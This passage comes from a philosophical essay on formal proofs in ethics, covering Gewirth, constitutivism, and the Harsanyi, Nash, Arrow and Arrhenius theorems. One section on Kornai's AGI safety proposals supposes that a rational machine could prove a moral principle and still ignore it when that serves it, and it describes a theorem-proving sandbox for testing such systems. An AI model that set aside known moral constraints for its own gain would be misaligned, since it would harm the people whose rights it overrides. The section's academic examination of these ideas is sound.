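
It also undermines the proof by contradiction for step 5. "I must have freedom" means that Agnes can't achieve anything without it, while "others may take it away" is about what other people are permitted to do. According to Pomona College's course notes, the two are compatible because the first is a factual statement about need and the second is a moral one. For example, two conscripts in opposing trenches both need to stay alive to achieve anything. One can fight hard for his life and still believe that the other does nothing wrong by shooting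 at him.

Deryck Beyleveld, who has defended Gewirth's argument for decades, answers this objection in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*.

Beyleveld thinks the critics misidentify the source of Agnes's right. On his view, she must claim some right because she could not otherwise understand herself as an agent, and her need determines only what she claims a right to.

Beyleveld starts from the principle that if Agnes wants to achieve something, she ought to defend whatever she needs for it or give up the goal. Someone who rejects this does not understand what it is to pursue a goal. Every goal requires freedom and well-being, so Agnes must accept that she ought to defend hers against interference she has not agreed to. She must accept this because she is an agent. Brian is also an agent, so she must treat his claim as she treats her own.

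This is a better argument than "I need it, so I have a right to it", but the conscripts are a problem for it too. Each can accept that every agent ought to defend his own life, simply because he is an agent. This principle treats them alike, but it gives neither a duty to spare the other. To derive that duty, Beyleveld has to show that "I ought to defend my life" commits a person to "you ought not to take it".

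One of Beyleveld's arguments for this is that Agnes can't defend her freedom if Brian has already taken it, so she must hold that he ought not to interfere. Another is that she must be opposed to interference, and that only claiming a right requires her to be. But a conscript can't defend his life once he is dead, and he is opposed to being shot. He can explain his opposition by saying that he wants to live, without claiming a right.

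Beyleveld's third argument is that if Agnes decided to treat all agents impartially, she would have to defend Brian's freedom as well as her own, and this would be impossible unless her original claim was already a claim to a right. But her decision to be impartial could be what creates the duty. In that case, the argument works only for people who have already made that decision.

Beyleveld recognises that this weaker result would still be useful. Anyone who holds that all agents deserve equal concern and respect must accept Gewirth's principle, even if the step from Agnes to Brian fails. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, states that all human beings are equal in dignity and rights, so its supporters should accept the principle. This seems right, but equal concern is a moral premise, and an amoralist can reject it without contradiction.

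Beyleveld also concedes that the "oughts" in the argument do not follow from logic or from the meanings of words. Agnes must accept them to avoid misunderstanding what it is to be an agent. If that is right, a proof assistant cannot settle whether the argument works, because someone has to write the requirements of self-understanding into the axioms, and the critics dispute those requirements.

### Why be an agent?

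Gewirth's argument is a form of constitutivism, the view that the norms of rationality, and perhaps morality, come from what it is to be an agent. *Agency, shmagency* (Enoch 2006) objects to all such views. The rules of chess tell you how to move a knight, but they bind you only if you have a reason to play chess. Similarly, even if agents must respect each other's rights, someone can ask why she should be an agent. She may be happy to be a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but lacks whatever feature is supposed to generate the norms.

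Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that an agent cannot step outside agency to consider whether it is worthwhile, as a chess player can with chess, because considering whether to do something is itself an exercise of agency. Even a person deliberating about suicide is looking for a good reason and working out how to act on it. The shmagent who asks "why should I be an agent?" is also asking for a reason, which only agents do.

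Enoch's supporters can answer that being unable to leave a game doesn't give you a reason to care about its rules. If kidnappers force a man to play chess all day, he may still see no point in winning. Ferrero could reply that this man is judging chess from outside the game, but that no one can judge agency from outside agency. But this shows only that we can't avoid using the standards of agency, not that they are correct. Ferrero grants that if we use those standards to evaluate agency itself, we might fail to justify it.

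*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* defends a different reply, that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This reply has some merit, since parents have reasons to feed their children whether or not they had a good reason to become parents.

Beyleveld replies to Enoch that if Agnes rejects the principle, she is still an agent but fails to understand what she is. He argues that she cannot sensibly ask why she should care, because she would be treating herself as someone with motives while implying that she is not an agent. He concludes that an "ought" needs no justification beyond the fact that every agent must accept it.

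None of these replies supports Gewirth's step from needs to rights. Nobody can escape acting for purposes and responding to reasons, but Brian does both when he plans how to lock Agnes up. Ferrero defends only the claim that agency is inescapable, and leaves open whether anyone can derive substantive moral norms from it. If the derivation fails, Brian can fully understand that he is an agent and still deny that Agnes has any rights against him.

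### Whether a proof would bind a rational machine

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, hoped to use Gewirth's argument to make artificial general intelligence safe. Any such system would act for purposes and reason about them, so the argument would apply to it. Kornai estimated that an AI would need to fail less than once in 10^64 logical operations to be a smaller threat than natural mass extinctions. No physical safety mechanism comes close to this reliability, but a mathematical proof might. No machine, however intelligent, can square the circle with ruler and compass, and Kornai wanted ethics to constrain machines in the same way.

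The comparison fails because a proof that an act is wrong, unlike a proof that it is impossible, does not guarantee that it will not happen. A machine can't square the circle because there is no way to do it, but there are many ways to lock someone in a cellar, even if doing so is provably wrong.

Kornai is aware of the difficulty. The philosopher Robert Nozick remarked that a person who doesn't mind being called irrational "can skip away happily maintaining his previous belief". People also live with contradictions all the time. Kornai's example is someone who thinks "I know I shouldn't, but" when eating cheesecake.

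Kornai's proposed solution is a second theorem, which would show that no system of logic can prove more than a certain basic system unless it also proves Gewirth's principle. Machines that rejected the principle would then be worse at reasoning and would lose out to machines that accepted it. Nobody has proved such a theorem. Even if someone did, it would apply only to what a machine can prove. A machine could prove Gewirth's principle, keep all the advantages of its logic, and still ignore the principle whenever that was useful, just as a tax evader may know tax law better than most honest taxpayers and still not pay.

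It is also unclear whether the machine would count humans as agents. Kornai suggests that, as a precaution, it could treat anything that looks and acts like an agent as one. Beyleveld argues for a similar rule, on the grounds that wrongly treating something as an agent violates nobody's rights, whereas failing to recognize a real agent does violate someone's rights. This is sensible, but the rule can still harm a real agent. For example, a hospital might refuse to switch off a machine that only seems to be an agent when a patient needs the electricity. The Isabelle proof avoids the problem by assuming essential agency, under which anyone who is an agent from her own perspective is also an agent from everybody else's.

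In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) treat the formalisation as the check that Kornai had asked for. They write that the principle binds any human or AI if we accept Gewirth's argument. But the Isabelle code shows only that the principle follows from the axioms, so a rational machine could reject the axiom Goodness 3 without making a logical mistake. The original version of that axiom makes everything possible obligatory, which might give the machine a reason to reject it.

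The 2023 proposal takes motivation more seriously. Hume wrote that reason is the slave of the passions, and Kornai and colleagues ask whether this should be true of an AI that combines a theorem prover with a learned system of drives. For such an AI to behave ethically, a principle like Gewirth's may have to override the drives. They don't know how to arrange this, so they plan to test different designs in a sandbox where an AI can only prove theorems. The tasks would progress from simple formulas to word problems, classical mathematics and finally moral reasoning. They acknowledge that much of this is still a research plan.

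The sandbox would keep the experiments safe but limit what they could reveal. If a system can only produce proofs, researchers can find out whether it can derive a principle about rights, but not whether it would respect anyone's rights when it could gain by violating them.

Kornai and colleagues expect that more rational systems will also be safer. This conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, associated with Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, that intelligence and final goals are independent. Dung points out in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that an opponent of the thesis must hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain which final goals a system has. That is a claim about how minds work, and a valid proof of a moral principle is not evidence for it. Researchers would have to test it by observing how systems behave, or build systems in which moral conclusions control action.

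### Five "undeniable" axioms

People are still trying Gewirth's strategy with other starting points. An essay posted online in April 2026 derives an ethics for AI in 568 steps from five axioms that its author considers undeniable: something exists, things are what they are, consciousness exists, contradictions are never true, and things act according to their nature.

None of these contains an "ought". Step 24 adds that a conscious being faces a choice between actions that sustain its existence and actions that do not, which is still a description. The first normative step is 41, where the author defines value as whatever sustains a being's functional identity. The next step makes this kind of coherence the standard for judging actions, and requirements of justice, property and truthfulness follow.

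A firefighter who knowingly gives her life to save a child can accept all five axioms and accept that her action will end her existence. She denies that this makes it a bad choice, without contradicting any of the axioms. Defining "value" as what sustains a being does not help, because she has no reason to grant that we ought to pursue value in this sense.

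## Why a proof that something is optimal does not prove that it is right

Gewirth looked for premises that no agent could deny, but economists who write about ethics usually require less of theirs. They list conditions that a good rule for choosing should meet, and then prove that only one rule meets them all. Such a proof is an optimality theorem, which shows that some rule or outcome is best, or the only acceptable one, by criteria stated in advance. But rival rules have valid optimality theorems too.

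### Three best places for a well

Two neighbours, Dora and Emil, can dig a shared well in one of three places. If they can't agree, they dig no well and both get 0. The table shows how much each would benefit from each place.

| Place | Dora | Emil | Sum | Product | Lower number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Middle | 7 | 3 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| South | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

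North has the highest sum, Middle has the highest product, and South is best by the maximin rule, which ranks places only by how their worst-off person fares. Drawing lots between the places would not beat the winner on any of these measures.

Two axioms support both the sum and something very close to maximin:

- Pareto: an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- Impartiality: swapping two people's numbers makes an outcome neither better nor worse.

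For the sum, we add a third axiom, Shifting: adding a fixed amount to one person's numbers in every outcome does not change the ranking. To prove that North is better than Middle, we compare North, (10, 1), with an imaginary place that gives (7, 4). Subtracting 7 from both of Dora's numbers and 1 from both of Emil's leaves (3, 0) and (0, 3). These are equally good by Impartiality, so (10, 1) and (7, 4) are equally good by Shifting. By Pareto, (7, 4) is better than Middle's (7, 3), so North is better than Middle. The same method shows that a higher total is always better.

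Suppose we replace Shifting with Priority, which says that an outcome is better if the worse-off person gains and the better-off person loses, as long as the better-off person does not end up below the other. South then beats both of the other places. These axioms lead to leximin rather than maximin. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, traces leximin to Amartya Sen. Leximin breaks ties by looking at the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Maximin does not, so it treats (4, 4) and (5, 4) as equally good, which violates Pareto.

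The product comes from a theorem about bargaining that John Nash published in 1950. Nash put four conditions on the deal that two people reach:

- No other deal is better for one of them and worse for neither.
- If the possible deals look the same when the two people change places, both get the same amount.
- Changing the zero or the unit of one person's scale does not change the deal.
- Removing deals that they would not have reached anyway does not change the deal.

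We can show that these conditions select Middle by dividing Dora's numbers by 7 and Emil's by 3, which the third condition allows. Middle becomes (1, 1), while North and South become roughly (1.43, 0.33) and (0.57, 1.33). No place or lottery between places now has a total above 2. If Dora and Emil could have any deal with a total of up to 2, the first two conditions would lead them to (1, 1). By the fourth condition, they still choose (1, 1), which is Middle, when only the real places are available.

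Each theorem has an axiom that supporters of the other rules can reject. If Emil had an illness that lowered all his numbers by 50, Shifting would still require the well to go in the north. Priority would require taking an enormous benefit from Dora to give Emil a tiny one. Under Nash's third condition, how much is at stake for each person makes no difference. If Emil has no other water and his numbers should all be ten times as large, South has the highest sum, at 44 against 37 and 20, but Nash's rule still selects Middle.

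### Morality as a bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from what rational people would agree to. His rule measures each person's concession as a share of the most they could have gained, and selects the option whose largest concession is smallest. In Middle, Dora concedes 3 of a possible 10 and Emil 1 of a possible 4, so the largest concession is 30%, compared with 75% in North and 60% in South.

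Gauthier's rule therefore agrees with Nash's if these three places are the only options. If the neighbours can also draw lots, Gauthier's rule selects a lottery with a 15 in 16 chance of Middle and a 1 in 16 chance of North. For two people, his rule is the one Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky derived in 1975 by replacing Nash's fourth condition. So this lottery, a fourth option, is also provably optimal.

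The outcome a bargaining theory selects also depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose Dora would get 6 without a well, because she has dammed the stream that Emil used to drink from. Her gains from North, Middle and South are now 4, 1 and −2, so she refuses South. The product of her gain and Emil's is 4 at North and 3 at Middle, so Nash's rule selects North, and Dora gets a better deal because she took Emil's water.

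Gauthier excluded such cases with a proviso that people may not improve their own position by making others worse off. The proviso is attractive, but it looks like a moral premise. Gauthier argued that accepting it is rational, though it isn't obvious why it would be rational for Dora if she is strong enough to keep the dam.

The economist Ken Binmore also builds a theory of fairness on Nash's work, but does not claim that its results are right in any absolute sense. *Natural Justice* (2005) treats norms of fairness as products of evolution that help people settle on one stable arrangement when many are possible. If this hypothesis about how people behave is correct, it explains why powerful people tend to get better deals, but it does not establish whether they should.

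Nash's rule has the advantage of never comparing Dora's gains with Emil's. Many economists think such comparisons make no sense. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, agrees with Harsanyi that if these economists were right, rational ethics would have little or no substantive content.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all added up people's welfare, but they gave little reason for adding it rather than combining it in some other way. In 1955, John Harsanyi supplied an argument for adding. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) consider his argument a strong candidate for the most important contribution to ethical theory in the last century.

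The argument concerns prospects, which assign probabilities to outcomes. It uses four axioms about which prospects are better than others:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as C, any prospect at least as good as B is also at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it remains better after we mix the same chance of C into both.
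- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture is worse.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that any ranking that satisfies such axioms can be represented by a utility scale. One such scale assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. An outcome has a utility of 0.7 on this scale if it is exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. One prospect is better than another if it has a higher expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Other scales for the same ranking differ only in their zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

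Harsanyi wrote about preferences, but Broome restates the theorem in terms of what is good for people. It then has three premises. What is good for each person satisfies the axioms, what is good overall satisfies them too, and the two are linked by a Pareto condition for prospects: if two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall, and if one is better for someone and worse for nobody, it is better overall. The conclusion is that overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

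W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here is a version of Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof with numbers. Suppose Dora's utility is 0.5 and Emil's is 0.8, and we want to find the overall utility of this outcome. On the overall scale, 0 means both have their worst outcomes and 1 means both have their best.

1. Consider two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives (0.5, 0.8) and tails gives (0, 0). In the second, heads gives (0.5, 0) and tails gives (0, 0.8).
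2. Dora has an even chance of 0.5 or 0 in both gambles, and Emil has an even chance of 0.8 or 0. The gambles are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto condition they are equally good overall.
3. The two gambles therefore have the same expected overall utility. Since (0, 0) has an overall utility of 0, the overall utility of (0.5, 0.8) must equal that of (0.5, 0) plus that of (0, 0.8).
4. For Dora, 0.5 is as good as an even chance of her best and worst outcomes, and Emil is at 0 either way. So (0.5, 0) is as good overall as an even chance of (1, 0) and (0, 0). If (1, 0) has an overall utility of 0.6, then (0.5, 0) has 0.3.
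5. By the same reasoning, if (0, 1) has an overall utility of 0.4, then (0, 0.8) has 0.32.
6. The answer is 0.3 + 0.32 = 0.62, which is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8.

The proof has no premise about adding people's utilities together. The addition comes from the rules of probability, because an expected utility is already a sum. The Pareto condition then lets us replace a case where two people benefit together with one where a coin flip decides which of them benefits.

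The proof assumes that we can combine any outcome for Dora with any outcome for Emil. Harsanyi relied on this assumption for decades before stating it in 1992. *Measure of Morality* (2025), a mathematical theory of egalitarian ethics, includes it as an explicit condition. Others have proved versions of the theorem without this assumption, but the weights are then no longer unique.

### Equal weights

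Nothing so far requires the weights to be equal. A society that gave (1, 0) an overall utility of 0.9 and (0, 1) only 0.1 would satisfy every axiom while counting Dora's interests nine times as heavily as Emil's. Harsanyi's original Pareto condition was weaker. It covered only cases where everyone is indifferent, so it allowed negative weights, under which a gain for Emil would make things worse.

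Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, that it makes no difference *who* has which level of welfare. This principle makes sense only if we can compare one person's welfare with another's. Together with the rest of the theorem, it implies that utility depends on welfare in the same way for everyone, apart from a constant that cancels out.

Harsanyi also argued for equal weights in another way. He imagined an observer with an equal chance of becoming anyone in society, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that he saw no need for a further assumption of equality, because such an observer would maximise the average of everyone's utilities. In the well case, the averages are 5.5, 5 and 4, so the observer chooses North.

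John Rawls also used a "veil of ignorance" to represent impartiality, but his observers have no probabilities, and he argued that they would choose by maximin, which would put the well in the south. The philosopher McCarthy objects that it is unclear what rationality requires of someone who is completely uncertain, whereas Rawls needs rationality to require maximin, not just allow it. That is a good objection to Rawls, but it doesn't show that an equal chance of being anyone is the right way to represent impartiality. Someone could reasonably think that being impartial has nothing to do with imagining a gamble.

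### How strong the premises are

Harsanyi called the theorem's philosophical assumptions "almost trivial" (quoted in Mongin 1994). They do look modest, and weakening them slightly does not easily avoid the conclusion. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the Pareto condition nearly holds, the overall ranking is still close to a weighted sum.

But the premises exclude more than they seem to. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* notes that continuity implies that no good is infinitely more valuable than another. So some tiny probability of death must be worth accepting to avoid a headache. Most people act as if they agree when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers, but some moral theorists hold that no number of minor harms could justify a death.

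The Pareto condition is plausible when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that the theorem does not extend to cases where people may have different beliefs. Suppose Dora and Emil bet their houses on opposite sides in an election, and each is 90% sure of winning. Both prefer the bet, but only because at least one of them is badly mistaken, so their agreement is hardly a reason to think the bet is a good idea.

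### The square root objection

Harsanyi concluded that his theorem justifies utilitarianism. Sen and later John Weymark objected that the theorem concerns utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's technical sense, while utilitarians want to maximise welfare.

Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her welfare, and compare these two outcomes:

| Outcome | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
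| Both have welfare 36 | 36 + 36 = 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| One has 100, the other 0 | 100 + 0 = 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

A utilitarian prefers the second outcome, but the first has more utility. A society that ranks prospects by expected total utility would choose the first, and it satisfies all of Harsanyi's axioms. Such a society is prioritarian, meaning that it gives a gain in welfare more weight if the gain goes to someone badly off. Broome therefore regards the theorem as the strongest argument for prioritarianism, assuming that equality is valuable.

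Kenneth Arrow had seen the problem in 1951. If we square everyone's utilities, we can describe the same people as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers. The original scale is more convenient for predicting choices, but Arrow saw no reason to give it special ethical significance. Doing so, he wrote, would let the distribution of income be "governed by the tastes of individuals for gambling".

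Harsanyi never really answered Sen's concern and, according to Greaves in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, seemed unable to grasp it. He replied that Sen was a utilitarian engaged in a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Broome thinks that Harsanyi was confused by the word "utility", which economists use both for a person's good and for a number that represents her preferences.

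To get from the theorem to utilitarianism, we need what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is better for a person than another if and only if it gives her more expected welfare. Utility would then be proportional to welfare, apart from the choice of zero. At first sight the hypothesis is implausible, because it implies that an even chance of 100 or 0 units of welfare, with an expected welfare of 50, is better for a person than a guaranteed 36. On the square root scale, the guaranteed 36 is better, with a utility of 6 against the gamble's expected utility of 5.

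The theorem is still informative without Bernoulli's hypothesis, because it ties our views about inequality to our views about risk. If a guaranteed welfare of 36 is better for one person than an even chance of 100 or 0, then 36 each is better for two people than 100 for one and 0 for the other. Anyone who accepts the premises and weights people equally cannot be both cautious about risk to one person's welfare and indifferent to inequality between people.

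### What a quantity of welfare means

Broome replies to Sen and Arrow by asking what it means for one amount of welfare to be larger than another. A plausible answer is that it counts for more when we weigh the two. If a guaranteed 36 is better for Dora than an even chance of 100 or 0, then the loss from 36 to 0 counts for more than the gain from 36 to 100. On Broome's account, this is a reason to think that the loss really is larger. If it is, 36 and 100 were the wrong measures of welfare, and their square roots, 6 and 10, are better ones. On the corrected scale, the outcome with more utility also has more welfare, so the counterexample disappears.

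Broome considers this a weak argument by itself, since the gamble might be worse simply because risk is bad. But Harsanyi's theorem makes it stronger, because the same utilities determine how gains and losses count both within one life and between people. Anyone who wants a different measure of welfare has to explain what the measure is for.

In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse pointed out. But he does not think their proposal gives utilitarianism an adequate normative basis.

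Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory. People moving boxes through doors of different sizes can easily find out which box is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a side or twice the volume. If "twice as much well-being" is similarly vague, Harsanyi could choose a precise meaning without changing the subject. A precise version of utilitarianism would then follow from his premises together with equal weights.

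Other ways to make welfare precise have their own assumptions. A hedonist could count the smallest noticeable increases in pleasure, or measure the rate at which certain neurons fire. Health economists ask how many years in poor health are worth one year in good health. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this last method assumes that welfare adds up over time, which rules out extra years becoming less valuable as a life gets longer.

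One could also try to close the gap with more axioms. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) add a separate measure of welfare to the formal theory, with conditions that make it agree with utility. Greaves objects that if "well-being" has no precise meaning outside the theory, the new symbol is uninterpreted mathematics. If it does have one, a prioritarian can reject the new conditions.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest a more direct argument for Bernoulli's hypothesis. Harsanyi's premises and impartiality together imply that the same attitude to risk is correct for everybody. If there must be a single correct attitude, they think risk neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. This is a fairly weak reason to favour neutrality, because everyone could also share a moderately cautious attitude. One might also find it hard to believe that a mountaineer and an accountant should treat risk in exactly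 the same way.

McCarthy thinks it hardly matters whether we call Harsanyi's conclusion utilitarian, since it appears to show what makes one prospect better than another. This is partly right, because two people who always make the same choices and disagree only about the word "welfare" have little left to argue about. But the theorem does not determine which choices we should make. To choose between the two outcomes in the table, we still need to know how much risk is good for a person, and we can't find that out by renaming the scale.

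### Tossing a coin for a kidney

*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) identifies another long debate about Harsanyi's theorem, which concerns fairness and began with an objection from Peter Diamond in 1967. Suppose a hospital has one kidney, and Dora and Emil need it equally. The outcome is (1, 0) if Dora gets it and (0, 1) if Emil does, and the two outcomes are equally good. The axioms imply that tossing a coin is no better than giving the kidney directly to either patient, since the total is 1 whatever happens. But most people think the hospital should toss the coin, because it gives both patients a chance.

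Diamond concluded that what is good overall need not satisfy expected utility theory. McCarthy has also defended ex-ante prioritarianism, which drops this premise and gives priority to people with worse *prospects*. In a simple version, we take the square root of each person's expected welfare and add the results. Handing the kidney to Dora scores 1, while tossing the coin scores √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41.

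This gives the right answer at first. But if the coin lands heads and Dora wins, giving her the kidney scores 1 and tossing again scores 1.41, so the hospital should toss again. The same is true after every toss, so the hospital will never give anyone the kidney. To stop, it has to count the first toss as having already given Emil his chance. That seems reasonable, but it makes the value of an outcome depend on how it came about.

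Broome keeps all the axioms and changes the description of the outcomes. He holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to the strength of those claims. A hospital cannot divide a kidney, but it can give people with equal claims equal chances. If it gives the kidney to Dora without tossing a coin, it treats Emil unfairly, and we can count this as a harm to him. If the harm is 0.2, the outcome is (1, −0.2), with a total of 0.8. Tossing the coin gives a total of 1, so it is better, and no axiom fails.

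We could rescue the axioms from any counterexample by adding details to the outcomes. To prevent this, we must decide which details matter, and that is a moral judgment. The new descriptions also conflict with the assumption that outcomes combine freely, which would allow a case in which Emil is *certain* to lose a fair toss. That case is logically impossible, so it isn't covered by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's defense of the assumption, which is that ethical theory can consider any logically possible case.

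In *Prioritarianism for prospects*, Wlodek Rabinowicz keeps Bernoulli's hypothesis and gives up the Pareto condition for prospects. On this view, priority for the badly off applies to final outcomes. Suppose two people can each have a welfare of 40 for sure, or a single coin toss can give them both 100 or both 0. By Bernoulli's hypothesis, the gamble is better for each of them, because its expected welfare is 50. But if we add up the square roots of their welfare, the sure option totals about 12.6, while the gamble has an expected total of 10. The sure option then ranks higher socially, even though it is worse for both people. This view also gives no reason to toss a coin for the kidney, because exactly one patient gets it either way.

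### What more mathematics could settle

All these theorems depend on someone's choice of axioms. Dora and Emil cannot learn from the proofs whether to accept Shifting or Priority, just as the doctor could not with Maximising and Worst-off. Mathematicians can sometimes show that several attractive axioms contradict each other, but we still have to decide which one to give up.

Somebody must also decide what the numbers measure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that their scale is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, but this does not show that it measures anything worth maximising. If the utilities represent what people want, we need a bridge principle to connect what Emil wants with what is good for him, because he might badly want something that harms him, such as another cigarette.

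A theorem about a group does not determine who belongs to the group. Slaveholders could apply Harsanyi's theorem to themselves alone, and the proof would be just as valid. Adding even one person can change which option has the highest total. Suppose a farmer called Flora lives downstream and would get −5 from North, 0 from Middle and 3 from South. The totals become 6, 10 and 11, so maximising the sum now favours South. Harsanyi's theorem also assumes a fixed population, so it cannot be used to judge whether it would be better for more people to exist. Others have extended it to cover this question, but only by adding axioms about the value of additional lives.

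The list of options matters too. If Dora and Emil had overlooked a fourth place that would give them 6 each, it would beat the other three on the sum, the product and the lower number. A computer could search thousands of sites for such a place, so more mathematics would help here. But it could not settle whether the list may include digging on Flora's land without asking her.

Finally, showing that an outcome is best does not show that anyone ought to bring it about. McCarthy and Greaves both treat these as separate questions. An act consequentialist thinks we should always choose the best prospect, while a rule consequentialist thinks we should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. A deontologist can agree that it would be better if the surgeon's five patients lived and the healthy man died, and still hold that the surgeon must not kill him.

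No further theorem about what is *better* could settle this disagreement. The word "obligatory" does not appear in Harsanyi's premises, so Pigden's proof about replacing words applies. If the premises entailed that choosing the best prospect is obligatory, they would also entail that choosing it is forbidden.

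## When plausible moral axioms contradict one another

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no model can satisfy every condition on some list. It matters when each condition seems necessary for a correct model, because if all of them were, no formal model of ethics could be normatively correct. The best-known impossibility theorems come from economics and concern voting and rights. Philosophers have since proved others about populations of different sizes, a case Harsanyi's theorem does not cover.

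### Arrow and Sen

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1950, is about rules that turn the rankings of individual voters into a ranking for the group. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, and the rule has to produce a complete and transitive ranking whatever the voters think. In its standard form, the theorem states that no such rule meets all three of these conditions:

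- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences the group always follows.

Majority voting meets all three, but its rankings are not always transitive. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

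Amartya Sen found a similar conflict in 1970 between individual liberty and the Pareto principle. In his example, either a prude or a lewd man could read the only copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Both prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so the Pareto principle ranks the first above the second. But if liberty gives each man the final say on whether he reads the book or nobody does, the lewd man reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above the prude reading it. Together these rankings form a cycle, so every option ranks below another.

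### The repugnant conclusion

Now consider three possible populations, where a life is worth living if its welfare is above 0:

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1,000 people at 100, and 10,000 more at 1 | 110,000 | 10 |
| B | 11,000 people at 11 | 121,000 | 11 |

Greaves's *Population axiology* sets out two principles that bear on this case. The Mere Addition Principle holds that adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make things worse. Non-Anti-Egalitarianism holds that a population in which everyone is equally well off is better than any population of the same size with less total welfare.

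Mere Addition implies that A+ is not worse than A, so if we can compare any two populations, A+ is at least as good as A. Non-Anti-Egalitarianism implies that B is better than A+. So by transitivity B is better than A, even though everyone in A is far better off than anyone in B.

We can then do the same to B. Adding 110,000 people at 0.11 and equalizing everyone's welfare slightly above the average gives 121,000 people at 1.21, and another round gives 1,331,000 people at about 0.13. Each round multiplies the number of people by 11 and their welfare by 0.11. Eventually we reach an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and by this argument, it is better than the original population of 1,000. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion in 1984. His version starts with ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life and ends with lives that might consist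 of assembly-line work, potatoes and Muzak.

Many people respond by rejecting Mere Addition, and Parfit came to doubt it for cases like A+, where the added lives are barely worth living. But it is odd to think that adding these people makes the world *worse*, since they aren't hurting anyone and, if they have any feelings about being alive, they are glad.

Others think creating happy people is neither good nor bad, but this view is hard to make precise. Suppose it means that a world with an extra person is exactly as good as the world without her. Then a world where she has a welfare of 5 and a world where she has a welfare of 100 are both as good as the world without her, and so as good as each other. John Broome, who made this argument, points out that the world where she has 100 is clearly better.

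### Arrhenius's theorem

Giving up Mere Addition does not end the trouble. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, proved a contradiction that does not use it. The theorem is about rankings of all possible finite populations that depend only on people's welfare. It assumes that the ranking is complete and transitive, that averages of welfare make sense, and that lives of various kinds are possible, from very good to slightly worse than nothing. No such ranking satisfies all six of these conditions:

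- Dominance: a population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.
- Addition: if it is bad to add some people who are all worse off than the existing ones, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are all worse off still.
- Priority: there is a number *n* such that, whoever else exists, adding *n* people with very high welfare and one with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 people with very low positive welfare.
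- No repugnance: there is an equal population with very high welfare that no population with very low positive welfare beats.
- No sadism: it is never better to add people with negative welfare than to add people with positive welfare.
- No anti-egalitarianism: an equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

To illustrate the proof with numbers, let 100 be a very high level of welfare and 1 to 4 be very low levels. Suppose that no low-welfare population is better than 1,000 people at 100, and that 1,000 is also the number that Priority requires. If the true numbers are larger, the same proof works with larger populations.

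| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| V | 201,000 people at 2 |
| W | 2,000 people at 100 and 199,000 at 1 |
| X | 2,000 people at 100 and one at −1 |
| Y | 1,000 people at 100 and 1,001 at 4 |
| Z | 1,000 people at 100 and 200,000 at 3 |

1. V is at least as good as W, because W is unequal and its average is just under 2.
2. W is at least as good as X. Both add people to the same 2,000, and only X adds someone with negative welfare.
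3. X is at least as good as Y, by Priority.
4. Y is at least as good as Z. To see why, suppose that it is worse. By the conditions against anti-egalitarianism and repugnance, Z is no better than 201,000 people at 4, who are no better than the 1,000 people at 100 by themselves. So Y would also be worse than those 1,000 people by themselves, which means that adding the 1,001 people at 4 was bad. But then adding 200,000 people at 3 is at least as bad, by Addition, so Y is not worse than Z after all.
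5. By transitivity, V is at least as good as Z. But V and Z both have 201,000 people, and everyone in Z is better off than everyone in V, so Z is better by Dominance.

Every theory of population has to break this chain somewhere.

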